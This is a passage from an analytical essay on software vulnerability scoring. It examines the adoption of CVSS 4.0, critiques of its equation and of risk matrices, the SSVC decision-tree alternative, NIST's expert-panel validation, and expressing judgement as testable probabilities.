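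But the evidence behind the ranking is still hard to check. FIRST's public files for developers, *cvss-resources*, contain vectors for testing calculators but not the comparisons, which FIRST does not appear to have published anywhere. Without them, outsiders cannot measure how often the experts disagreed, rerun Elo with other settings or see whether software vendors ranked flaws differently from their customers. These checks matter because the participants were volunteers from the SIG's own circle, so an Elo prediction about "an expert" is a prediction about people like them. It is a separate question whether consistent votes would establish that severity is a quantity.

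### Adoption

Version 4.0 has spread slowly. In December 2025, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reported in *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About* that 25.9% of the 43,002 CVEs published that year had a version 4.0 score. The scores came from 232 sources, but one of them, the vulnerability database VulDB, supplied 49%.

Garrity also listed 15 large sources that had scored many CVEs but had not used version 4.0. CISA and NIST had scored the most, with more than 7,000 each, and the list also included Red Hat, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Cisco and SAP. All of these organisations except CISA had staff among the SIG members whom FIRST thanks in the specification. Garrity says the usual reasons for not using version 4.0 are limited resources, the need to change tools, and a belief that it adds work without adding much value.

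Early statistics show lower severity under version 4.0 than under version 3, largely because of VulDB's share of the entries and the way it scores them. Garrity found fewer high and critical ratings under version 4.0, but most of the gap closed after he removed VulDB's entries. VulDB consistently answers "none" for damage to other systems, which keeps its scores down.

At a CVE Program workshop in October 2025, Allor and Nick Leali of Cisco warned that version 4.0 is "not a drop-in replacement" for version 3.1. Participants agreed that organisations still mostly use the published Base score alone. For those organisations, the experts' work on the other 234 sets has no effect. Adding threat information can make a large difference. The file-sharing flaw's score drops from 9.3 to 8.1 if the user records that there are no known attacks and no public attack code. FIRST has since issued a *Consumer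 Implementation Guide* that shows users how to add threat and environment metrics in stages.

In 2026, the CNAs increasingly choose which version to use. The NVD still describes its own scoring as version 3.1, and it now scores far fewer entries. According to figures compiled by Dror Poleg, the share of new CVEs with an NVD version 3 rating fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026. Most entries still carry a score from whoever reported them, so version 4.0 will replace 3.1 only if the vendors that helped design it start publishing version 4.0 scores.

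## The view that ordered ratings cannot carry the arithmetic

Until vendors switch to version 4.0, most published scores will go on coming from the version 3 equation. In December 2018 five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, published "Towards Improving CVSS", arguing that nobody had justified that equation. They were Jonathan Spring, Eric Hatleback, Allen Householder, Art Manion and Deana Shick. Manion belonged to the CVSS SIG, so he was criticising his own group's work. The five returned to the subject in a magazine article, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), *Time to Change the CVSS?*

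The security researcher Dave Aitel summarized the 2018 paper's three main complaints in a mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019): qualitative ratings do not convert into quantities, higher scores may not mean higher risk, and people apply the questions inconsistently. Anyone can check the first complaint using only the equation, but checking the second requires data on attacks and checking the third requires data on scorers.

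### What the multiplication assumes

CVSS version 3 rates Attack Complexity as Low or High. These ratings show which of two attacks is easier, but not by how much. The equation replaces them with 0.77 and 0.44 and multiplies, so a low-complexity attack always gets 1.75 times as many exploitability points as an otherwise identical high-complexity one. That proportion is meaningful only if ease of attack is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, and nobody has measured it that way.

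In a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion compared this arithmetic to adding "fastest + fastest". Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) make the same point about subtraction in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. They grade evidence of attacks as "none", "PoC" (proof of concept, roughly a known way to carry out the attack) or "active", and call active minus PoC "nonsense".

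Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, described how CVSS got its numbers: "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit". One of the weights he singled out was 0.94. Version 3 multiplies a score by it when a user reports, in the optional threat questions, that only proof-of-concept code exists. This lowers the file-sharing server's score from 9.8 to 9.3. The words "proof of concept" don't imply a cut of 6% rather than 2% or 40%.

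Two years later, Manion (2019), *Modifying CVSS for ICS and Other Meaningful Uses*, made the point with a joke. The audience was told to round any CVSS score to a whole number, so that 7.4 becomes 7, then double it, add 9, subtract 3, halve the result, subtract the rounded score and add 8. The answer is always 11, because subtracting the rounded score removes the starting number.

The joke is unfair to CVSS in one respect, because the real equation does respond to its inputs. Making one answer worse never lowers the Base score, so the equation will not rank a flaw below another if it is at least as bad in every respect.

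Few pairs of flaws can be ranked by the order of the answers alone. The eight questions allow 2,496 vectors, excluding those for flaws that do no damage, and these form about 3.1 million pairs. One vector is at least as bad as the other on all eight questions in only about 10% of those pairs, counting a change of scope as worse. In the rest, each flaw is worse in some respect, so their ranking depends on the weights.

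### One weight, two rankings

Two hypothetical flaws each do high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with scope unchanged. Neither attack needs an account or any action by a user. The local flaw requires access to the machine itself, but the attack is simple. The network flaw can be exploited over the internet, but the attack is complex. Impact is 5.873 for both, so their ranking depends on Exploitability.

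- Local flaw: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.515, for a total of 8.388 and a score of 8.4
- Network flaw: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221, for a total of 8.094 and a score of 8.1

If the weight for high complexity were raised from 0.44 to 0.55, it would still be below the 0.77 for low complexity, so every category would keep its place in the order.

| Weight for high complexity | Local flaw | Network flaw |
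|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (official) | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.50 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.55 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

A company that fixes its highest-scoring flaws first would fix the local flaw before the network flaw under the official weight, but would reverse that order under the other weight. FIRST's definition of high complexity fits both weights equally well.

The severity labels that the SIG gave its mathematicians can't resolve the question either, because every score in the table is in the High band.

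CVSS 4.0 also reverses the order of the two flaws. It scores the local flaw 8.6 and the network flaw 9.2, whether the scorer records the difficulty as attack complexity or as an attack requirement. Perhaps the old weights misrepresented what SIG members thought, or perhaps their opinion changed. Splitting the complexity question may also have affected the comparison. In any case, a team that trusted the old order, with the local flaw at 8.4 and the network flaw at 8.1, was relying on a ranking that the standard's maintainers did not keep.

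A much smaller change can reverse the order of two flaws. Suppose one flaw lets an attacker read everything on a server but do nothing else, and another does limited damage of all three kinds. If both are as easy to attack as the file-sharing server, they score 7.5 and 7.3. Raising the weight for Low damage from 0.22 to 0.25 lifts the second flaw to 7.6.

The official weights may still be right, but the order of the categories cannot justify them, so the justification has to come from somewhere else. CERT/CC's *Current state of practice*, which cites the 2018 paper, says the CVSS group "has not justified the use of the formula either formally or empirically". Even inside the SIG, Manion told TechTarget, "We didn't even write it down that well".

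Manion also objected that CVSS gives everyone the same weights, even though the operator of a safety-critical machine may care far more about keeping it running than about keeping its data secret. This is true of the Base score, but version 3's environmental metrics let users mark confidentiality, integrity or availability as more important, which multiplies the corresponding damage weight by 1.5, or as less important, which halves it. These two multipliers also lack a justification.

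### Words into numbers

Organisations do similar arithmetic on risks of every kind. The 2002 edition of NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, gave high, medium and low likelihood the values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, gave high, medium and low impact the values 100, 50 and 10, and multiplied the two. A risk with low likelihood and high impact scored 10, which the guide classed as low. If NIST had chosen 0.2 for low likelihood, the same risk would have scored 20 and counted as medium.

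The 2012 revision has five levels and gives each a range on a scale of 0 to 100 and a single value on a scale of 0 to 10. "Low" is 5 to 20, or 2; "moderate" is 21 to 79, or 5; and "high" is 80 to 95, or 8. "Moderate" therefore covers more than half of the longer scale. If an assessor multiplies the single values, a risk with moderate likelihood and moderate impact scores 25 and ranks above one with low likelihood and very high impact, which scores 20. If "moderate" were 4 instead of 5, the first risk would score 16 and rank below the second.

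NIST's 2012 guide gives assessors a risk matrix to use instead of multiplication. The matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side, levels of impact along the other and an overall rating in each cell. It avoids arithmetic on labels, but it can still rank risks wrongly.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the reasons in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). One of his examples is a matrix with two levels each for probability and loss. A probability above 50% counts as high, as does a loss above half the maximum, which is $500,000 if losses can reach $1 million. The matrix rates a risk low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are.

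- Risk A is a 40% chance of losing $350,000. Both levels are low, so the matrix rates it low. The expected loss is $140,000.
- Risk B is a 65% chance of losing $100,000. The probability is high, so the matrix rates it medium. The expected loss is $65,000.

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is more than twice B's. For both risks, the probability and the loss in millions add up to 0.75. If that is true of all a company's risks, every risk the matrix rates medium has a smaller expected loss than every risk it rates low, so a random ranking would be more accurate. A company with frequent small incidents and rare large ones could be in roughly this position.

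Cox also proved that if a matrix meets the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell, no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Risk changes along a shared edge, so a point just inside the green cell at the high end would be larger than a point just inside the red cell at the low end. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

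NIST's 2012 matrix has the same problem if an assessor reads its ranges as percentages, which the guide does not require. A 20% chance of losing 95% of the worst possible amount is rated low, while a 21% chance of losing 21% of it is rated moderate. The expected loss is 19% of that amount for the risk rated low and 4.4% for the one rated moderate.

Cox's results are less damaging where likelihood and loss rise together, since the matrix then tends to get the order right. They also differ from the objection to CVSS, because Cox assumes that the labels stand for real probabilities and losses and shows how much information a matrix loses. Nobody has established that "low complexity" in CVSS stands for a quantity at all, so there is no true figure that could show the ranking of the local and network flaws to be wrong.

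### The dispute over Stevens's rules

The critics' case depends on a rule that statisticians have disputed for decades. Stevens held that the type of scale determines which calculations make sense. Applied strictly, his rule forbids even averaging ordinal ratings. But he conceded that researchers often got fruitful results from such "illegal" statistics.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord mocked the rule in a 1953 story about football shirts. A professor sells shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. Stevens's rules forbid averaging shirt numbers because they are only names. A statistician averages them anyway and shows that chance alone would hardly ever produce an average so low. He explains that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

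The statistician's calculation is sound because he wants to know whether the machine handed out numbers fairly, and an average can answer that. It would not measure how well the students play. Similarly, an average of CVSS scores could show that one vendor scores its flaws lower than another does, but not that its flaws are less severe.

In "Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading" (1993), Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued that the scale type of any set of numbers depends on what someone wants to know from them, so an analyst can't determine it from the numbers alone and then forbid certain calculations. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. The guests used the winning number in three ways, all of them correct. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which treats 126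 as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. A man with ticket 56 realised that he had come too early to win, which treats it as a position in an order.

The Apgar score, used in medicine, is a good example of ordinal arithmetic that works. A doctor or midwife rates a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds up the ratings. Nobody has shown that a point for breathing equals a point for colour. But in a 2001 study of 132,228 babies born at term, Casey, McIntire and Leveno found that 244 in 1,000 of those who scored 0 to 3 five minutes after birth died within 28 days, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10. Manion included the Apgar score in his 2017 slides as a possible model for rating vulnerabilities.

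This reply answers the strong form of the objection, that arithmetic on ordered categories is always meaningless. It does not answer a weaker but still serious form, that there is no reason to trust untested arithmetic. That objection applied in 2018, when the SIG had published no test that others could repeat. Mell and colleagues, with Spring as a co-author, later tested the equation against SIG members' opinions.

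A test also justifies a set of weights only to the precision with which it can distinguish them from other weights. Hospitals use Apgar totals in broad groups, but teams that fix a vulnerability scored 8.4 before one scored 8.1 rely on much finer distinctions.

### SSVC, the critics' alternative

The critics proposed dropping the numbers. Manion's 2019 talk included an early draft of what became SSVC, the decision-tree method behind CISA's deadlines. The draft graded a flaw's threat, exposure and possible harm in simple categories and gave a verdict of "never", "next" or "now". Spring and colleagues, who include four of the five critics, describe version 2 of SSVC.

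SSVC has separate trees for organisations that make software, those that run it and those that coordinate the response to new flaws, because their decisions differ. The tree for an organisation that runs the software ends in one of four actions:

- defer, meaning do nothing for now
- scheduled, meaning fix it during routine maintenance
- out-of-cycle, meaning fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary
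- immediate, meaning put everyone on it and halt normal operations if need be

Spring and colleagues use a flaw in a Medtronic insulin pump, CVE-2018-14781, as a worked example. If the patient has turned on certain remote-control options, an attacker can record a radio command and replay it to deliver an unwanted dose. The NVD gave the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3 (medium). A fictional hospital that issues the pumps uses the version 1 tree to decide how fast to act.

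1. **Exploitation.** The analyst finds no reported attacks and no ready-made attack code. But recording and replaying a signal is a standard technique that needs only ordinary tools, so the answer is "PoC".
2. **Exposure.** The attacker nearly always has to be close to the patient, so the answer is "small". A phone app that talks to the pump makes "controlled" a reasonable alternative.
3. **Mission impact.** The hospital's mission is to help patients and do no harm. A pump that an attacker can turn against its user defeats one essential function, while surgery and emergency care carry on. The answer is "MEF failure", the failure of a mission-essential function.
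4. **Safety impact.** An overdose can kill within hours, but emergency treatment could plausibly save the patient, so the answer is "hazardous". If the hospital had no way of noticing a faulty pump, it could be "catastrophic".

These answers lead to "out-of-cycle". The analyst has not added or multiplied anything, and a doctor who disagrees can see which answer to challenge.

Spring and colleagues ran nine vulnerabilities through the method in a pilot study. Four of them show how far its advice can depart from CVSS:

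| Vulnerability | NVD's CVSS Base score | SSVC advice to the organisation running the system |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Struts, web software | 10.0 | Out-of-cycle |
| Sage XRT Treasury, finance software | 8.8 | Scheduled |
| Siemens industrial network module | 7.8 (version 2) | Immediate |
| Medtronic insulin pump | 5.3 | Out-of-cycle |

SSVC ranks the Siemens module first, largely because attackers were already exploiting it and it affected safety. The finance software ranks lower because the analysts had no evidence of attacks. Both choices are sensible, but the comparison can't show that SSVC's advice is better, since nobody recorded what happened to organisations that followed either method.

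### The judgements inside the tree

A decision tree still relies on expert weighting. CVSS has a limited number of answer combinations, so anyone can write its equation as a tree, and Spring and colleagues print part of one. In CVSS 3.1, experts use an equation to set the scores for all 2,592 combinations, whereas in SSVC people choose the action for each combination. Those choices involve the same kind of trade-off as setting a weight.

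The insulin pump shows how much the choices matter. Version 2 of SSVC merges safety and mission impact into one rating, which is "high" for the pump, and adds a question about how useful the flaw is to an attacker. Given the pump's other answers, the suggested version 2 tree gives "scheduled" for any answer to the new question and for either "small" or "controlled" exposure. The hospital that should have worked overtime under version 1 can now wait for routine maintenance. The evidence about the pump is the same, but the SSVC team changed its mind about which combinations deserve which action, with much the same effect as raising a CVSS weight from 0.44 to 0.55.

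The merged rating also involves a trade-off. An organisation's complete failure, with no more than minor harm to anyone, is rated "very high", as is a catastrophic effect on safety. Spring and colleagues reason that an organisation will want to give the highest priority to cases where someone will die or the organisation will go bankrupt. This is a value judgement that a patient might not share, though it may fairly describe how organisations behave.

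SSVC does have an advantage here. Its trees are public files with one row for each combination of inputs, so a critic can object to a particular row. Spring and colleagues also encourage users to change the actions to suit their own tolerance for risk, whereas CVSS users cannot change the weight for high complexity.

A decision tree avoids the arithmetic but gives a coarse result. The version 2 tree for organisations that run software has 108 combinations, and 69 of them lead to "scheduled". A team with 500 flaws marked "scheduled" gets no help in deciding where to start. Spring and colleagues suggest that a tree with four outcomes may be too big once it passes 60 combinations, as theirs does, because analysts are then gathering details that rarely affect the decision.

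Spring and colleagues reply that CVSS doesn't really help there either, because its finer distinctions are mostly noise. In part of their argument, they mistakenly take the acceptable deviation of 0.5 to mean that CVSS scores are accurate to within half a point, and conclude that with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) error a score of 8.9 is "really 60% high and 40% critical". CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, part of the online documentation for SSVC, repeats the claim.

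The percentages would be about right if 0.5 were the standard deviation of the error, because 42% of the curve would then lie above 9.0. But 0.5 is the acceptable deviation, which concerns the gap between a score and a severity band. Mell and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a margin of accuracy around a score.

Spring and colleagues have better evidence in a 2018 study by Luca Allodi and others, which they cite for errors of 1.5 to 2.5 points when people score real vulnerabilities. Errors that large would exceed most differences between scores in the same severity band. But they arise when people choose the wrong categories, and SSVC also depends on people choosing categories.

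The pilot study shows that this is a serious problem for SSVC. Six analysts, five of whom had helped write the method, rated the nine vulnerabilities from identical information sheets. Spring and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for evidence of exploitation, but only 0.15 for mission impact and 0.12 for safety impact. It was 0.30 for the action recommended to organisations running the software, and on at least one vulnerability two analysts differed by two steps on the four-step scale.

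The team rewrote several definitions after the test but did not repeat it before releasing version 2. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need empirical testing before anyone considers them fit for use, the same standard they had set for CVSS.

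## The view that the score is a sound record of expert opinion

In November 2022 NIST published a test of the version 3 Base equation. Peter Mell of NIST led the work, and Jonathan Spring, one of the five critics from Carnegie Mellon, was the second author. Mell and colleagues concluded that the equation ranks vulnerabilities much as members of the CVSS SIG would.

### The opaque-box defence

Mell and colleagues concede most of the critics' points. They write that "such math is invalid in most cases", referring to assigning numbers to ordered categories and then multiplying them. They also accept that the SIG developed the equation in private and that people can't understand it by reading it.

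Their defence is that none of this matters if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. The equation is then an opaque box, which nobody has to explain as long as it gives the right outputs. Engineers have often relied on technology before anyone knew exactly why it worked. The SIG built the equation to extend its members' opinions to every vector, so the right output is the ranking those members would give.

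This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the arithmetic has no justification, because a successful test would supply one. But it would only justify fixing the highest-scoring flaws first, or fixing everything above a cut-off. A team still couldn't average the scores across a network or draw conclusions from the size of the gaps between them.

FIRST's standard goes beyond that limit when it multiplies the Base score by weights for threat information. Mell and colleagues left those equations out of their test. Researchers also do arithmetic with the scores. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) proposed combining several scoring systems in a weighted composite, which makes sense only if the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful.

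### Twelve experts and 66 vectors

The test used the 66 vectors that the NVD had assigned most often. In January 2021 they covered 90% of the 73,446 CVEs with a version 3.1 score. The most common was the file-sharing server's vector, with 9,979 CVEs, followed by the cross-site scripting vector that scores 6.1.

Twelve SIG members, including Spring, volunteered to rank the vectors. Most of the others worked for technology companies such as Cisco, Microsoft, Dell and Juniper. Each expert used a version of the sorting program from the earlier experiment with 65 vectors. They pressed one of five buttons to rate a new vector as much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe than one already placed. Vectors that an expert rated equal shared a place in that expert's ranking.

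The experts took 3.5 hours on average and made about 216 comparisons each. The 66 vectors form 2,145 pairs, so each expert directly judged only about a tenth of them, and the program inferred the rest. If an expert had judged A worse than B and B worse than C, the program ranked A as worse than C. This saves a lot of time, but one careless answer can misrank a vector against many others.

### Merging the rankings

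A voting rule then combined the twelve rankings. Suppose five experts rank flaw A as worse than flaw B, four rank B as worse and three rank them equal. The program pairs each vote for B with a vote for A and replaces each pair with one vote for "equal". This adds four "equal" votes to the original three and leaves one vote for A, so the panel's verdict is that the flaws are equally severe.

Mell and colleagues reason that if experts can't agree on which of two flaws is worse, the flaws are probably close in severity. That is plausible when everyone finds the choice difficult. But the verdict would also be "equal" if half the panel thought the first flaw much worse and the other half thought the second much worse. If nobody votes "equal", one side needs eight of the twelve votes to win, so even a seven-to-five majority counts as a tie.

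Majority votes can also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The program therefore added the verdicts to the joint ranking one at a time, starting with those that had the most support, and dropped any that conflicted with the ranking so far. It dropped 130 of the 2,145 verdicts.

The merged ranking had 16 levels, and the largest held 12 vectors. The equation gives the same 66 vectors 30 different scores, so it separates some vectors that the panel as a whole placed on the same level. Mell and colleagues warn against reading much into the figure of 16, because the number of levels grew as they added vectors and might have kept growing.

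### Finding the nearest scores

A ranking contains no scores to compare with those from CVSS, so Mell and colleagues looked for a set of scores that kept the order of the merged ranking and was as close to the CVSS scores as possible. Their program gave each level the median CVSS score of its vectors, and changed that score only if it would otherwise break the order or leave too small a gap where the panel had said "much more severe".

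If a level held three vectors with CVSS scores of 7.1, 7.5 and 7.8, for example, the program would give all three 7.5. CVSS would then be off by 0.4, 0 and 0.3 points. Using the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores instead, 7.45, would reduce the largest distance to 0.35 but slightly raise the average. Mell and colleagues tried both methods:

| Method for choosing the comparison scores | Average distance from CVSS | Largest distance from CVSS |
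|---|---|---|
| Median, to keep the average distance small | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Midpoint, to keep the largest distance small | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The report's summary gives an average of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40, but the two figures come from different sets of comparison scores. Mell and colleagues explain this and defend it on the grounds that each figure is the best they found for its measure. They advise readers uncomfortable with this approach to use the second row.

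The distances are small by either method. If the panel had rated all 66 vectors equal, the best single score would have been 6.5, and CVSS scores would have differed from it by 1.3 points on average. The method therefore did not guarantee a close match, so the actual average of 0.13 is evidence that SIG members rank common vectors much as the equation does.

For 65 of the 66 vectors, the comparison score and the CVSS score also fell in the same severity band. The exception was a flaw that does high damage of all three kinds but requires the attacker to be on the local network and have an administrator's account. Its CVSS score is 6.8 (medium), and its comparison score was 7.2 (high).

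Mell and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out one expert each time, to see how much the results depended on individuals. The average distance hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest distance rose from 0.40 to an average of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the original figure is less reliable.

These standard deviations understate the uncertainty because any two of the eleven-person panels had ten members in common. The usual correction for this overlap roughly triples the standard deviation for the average distance, to about 0.06. A new panel of SIG members would probably still have come close to the equation on average.

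### Disagreement within the panel

The experts as a group matched the equation better than they matched one another. On average, two panel members disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of vectors. They ranked the vectors in opposite orders for 14.4% of all pairs, and for another 8.1% one of them called the vectors equal and the other did not.

One expert at first disagreed with the others on 82.1% of pairs. That expert had rated everything backwards, ranking the file-sharing server's vector among the least severe and a data leak that needs local access and an administrator's account among the most severe. After Mell and colleagues reversed the ranking and checked with the expert, the disagreement fell to 25.8%. A partial reversal would be harder to spot, because someone who misread the buttons for only part of a session would look much like a colleague with unusual opinions.

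Another expert finished in 43 minutes and, once the reversed ranking was corrected, disagreed with the rest of the panel more than anyone else did, on 35.2% of pairs. This expert offered to repeat the exercise more carefully, and took 48 minutes. The new ranking differed from the old one on 27.9% of pairs, a larger difference than was typical between two members of the panel.

Mell and colleagues ran the whole analysis three times, with the first ranking, the second, and a merger of the two. The main results changed by at most 0.04 points. They attribute the small size of the changes to the voting rule, which they say smooths out one person's inconsistencies. They kept the first ranking to avoid appearing to manipulate the data.

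In *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion*, Mell (2021) had already used the experiment with 65 vectors to check whether people repeat their own rankings. The three participants, including Mell, were computer security scientists but not experienced vulnerability analysts, so the experiment is better evidence about the sorting method than about experts.

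Two rankings of the 65 vectors by the same person disagreed on an average of 440 pairs, and two by different people disagreed on an average of 622. Mell reports these as 10.58% and 14.96%, which come from dividing by 4,160. But 65 vectors form only 2,080 pairs, so 4,160 counts each pair twice. Unless the 440 and 622 also count each pair twice, the correct rates are 21.2% and 29.9%.

On either reading, the researchers disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the disagreement in the NIST panel may therefore have come from individual inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. The researchers' rankings were still far from random. On Mell's measure of the distance between two rankings, one person's attempts were 496 apart on average and different people's were 614 apart, compared with 1,432 for randomly ordered lists.

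Mell recommended that each expert sort a set three times to reduce such errors. Eleven of the twelve SIG members sorted theirs only once, so their consistency is unknown. The other member, who was the fastest on the panel, volunteered to sort a second time.

### Other scores that would pass

The comparison scores come from CVSS itself, so a close match cannot show that CVSS scores are set at the right level. If FIRST subtracted a full point from every score, the file-sharing server would get 8.8 and drop out of the critical band. The experts' ranking would stay the same and the program would choose comparison scores one point lower, so the average and largest distances would not change.

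The figure of 65 out of 66 has the same weakness. The experts only compared pairs, and nobody asked them where "high" begins. The figure shows that CVSS scores usually share a band with comparison scores derived from them. Mell and colleagues also report an acceptable deviation of 0.20, lower than the specification's 0.5. But the SIG's 0.5 concerned severity labels that its members had assigned by hand, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

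Mell and colleagues had a good reason to choose comparison scores close to CVSS. Many sets of scores fit the panel's ranking, and picking a more distant one would overstate the equation's error. But this also makes their result weaker than it sounds, because although SIG opinion does not contradict the CVSS scores by much, it would fit many other scores equally well.

Distance in points is also an indirect test of ranking, and the opaque-box defence requires only that the ranking be right. Two of the 66 vectors are variants of the file-sharing flaw, which version 3.1 scores 8.8 if a user must click something and 8.1 if the attack is complex instead. If the panel had thought the complex attack worse, comparison scores of 8.4 for the click variant and 8.5 for the complex one would have matched its opinion. Both are within 0.4 points of the CVSS scores, so the test could have recorded a reversed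 ranking as a small error.

The SIG may have held that opinion. It built version 4.0 from its members' comparisons and released it a year later. In that version, the complex attack scores 9.2 and the one that needs a click past a warning scores 8.6. The questions changed between the versions, so these scores are not proof. Mell and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,145 pairs the equation and the panel ranked in different orders, which would have tested the ranking directly.

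### Maintainers as judges

All twelve experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS and co-authored the report. Mell did not vote, but he had helped to build an earlier version of the system, and Reid and colleagues single him out for special thanks in their history of version 2. Spring's involvement is somewhat reassuring, since he had publicly argued that the equation was unjustified.

Mell and colleagues chose SIG members because the equation is supposed to represent SIG opinion. SIG members were the right people to ask about that narrow claim, but they already know the existing scores. Anyone who has worked with CVSS for years will have seen the file-sharing server's vector scored 9.8 many times, and may rank it near the top partly for that reason. The equation would then match the experts' opinions because its scores had helped to form them.

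To prevent this, Mell and colleagues told the experts to rely on their own opinions and not on existing scores. That would stop an expert from opening a CVSS calculator, but it wouldn't make them forget what they had already learned.

Mell and colleagues also found that the average distance from CVSS fell as they added experts to the panel, and then levelled off. They tried every possible panel of each size, including all 792 panels of five. They interpret the fall as the "wisdom of crowds", with individual mistakes cancelling out. But the same pattern would appear if every expert half-remembered the CVSS scores and made some mistakes, because adding experts would cancel out the mistakes but not the shared memory.

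Memory can't be the whole explanation, because if the experts had only been recalling scores, they would have disagreed with one another much less, and version 4.0 would have kept more of the old ranking. A panel of people who know vulnerabilities well but have never used CVSS could show how much memory contributes, though such people may be hard to find.

### The vectors outside the test

The experts ranked 66 of the 2,496 vectors that describe any damage. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor FIRST has formally evaluated the equation's scores for the other 2,430. Those vectors covered a tenth of scored CVEs in 2021. If that share has not changed, they would cover about 10,000 of the more than 100,000 CVEs recorded so far in 2026.

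Choosing the most common vectors was sensible, but it left parts of the equation almost untested. Half of all possible vectors involve a change of scope, but only nine of the 66 chosen do. Only four of those nine describe high damage of all three kinds, which is where the term raised to the 15th power matters most. Only one of the 66 requires physical access to the machine.

The sample also does not settle the dispute over the local flaw that scores 8.4 and the complex network flaw that scores 8.1, because its 66 vectors include the network flaw's but not the local flaw's.

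The test also started with completed vectors, so it did not cover the mistakes people make when filling them in. Wunder and colleagues found that such mistakes are common among ordinary users.

### Agreement and accuracy

Even a perfect match with SIG opinion would not show that the opinion is right. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis of roughly 132,000 scored vulnerabilities that found no clear correlation between CVSS severity and the likelihood of exploitation. CVSS is meant to measure only severity, but the NIST panel's ranking is not evidence about harm either, because nobody compared it with the damage from real attacks.

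Some defenders of CVSS argue instead that it is useful. Romanosky told CyberScoop that he recognises it is imperfect but has "yet to see anyone" produce something better. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco said he had yet to see a successful programme that ignored the Base score. CISA has since issued deadlines that are not based on that score, although it is too early to know whether they work better. A shared scale can be convenient even if its numbers are somewhat arbitrary, so this argument supports having a common score more than it supports the CVSS equation.

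NIST looked for a better standard than opinion. When it released a draft of the study in June 2022, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) wrote that ground truth for CVSS "has not been available" and asked readers to suggest data that could provide it. In the final version, published five months later, the equation was still evaluated only against SIG members' opinions.

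## The view that judgement should be stated as probabilities and tested

NIST had no ground truth to test severity scores against. Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen would avoid that problem by asking experts for probabilities and ranges of loss, which are still opinions but can be checked against later events. For example, an analyst might say that a company has a 25% chance of a break-in through its file-sharing server in the next twelve months, and be 90% sure that a break-in would cost between $100,000 and $2 million.

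Hubbard defines measurement broadly, as any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity, so even a wide range can record a measurement. Jack Jones, who created the Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) method, requires a unit of measurement. He says in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"* that a typical risk score "might be numeric but it's not quantitative", because it has no such unit. He wants frequencies, percentages and sums of money instead.

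An estimate with a unit, such as dollars, can be tested, but the unit doesn't make it accurate. An analyst who invents a figure of $2 million knows no more than one who invents a score of 8.4, but somebody can later compare the $2 million with an invoice. The case for this view therefore depends on whether anyone makes that comparison.

### Words for odds

Experts who dislike numbers often use words such as "likely" instead. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate and later ran the CIA office responsible for such documents, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds.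 Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

They had approved the same sentence but disagreed about almost everything it was meant to say. No attack came, but that doesn't show who was right, because an event given a 65% chance should fail to happen about a third of the time. They could have found out whose judgement was better by recording probabilities for many estimates and comparing them with what happened.

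Kent proposed a table of fixed meanings, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Organisations have since chosen different numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, while British intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 75%.

Readers don't necessarily follow such tables. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities they conveyed. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of the roughly 10,000 participants read the terms as the IPCC intended. People took high probabilities as lower than the IPCC meant and low ones as higher. Giving readers the numbers raised the figure to 40%, but most people still misread the text.

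Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a term's range where the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers did better when the official meanings followed how people already used the words.

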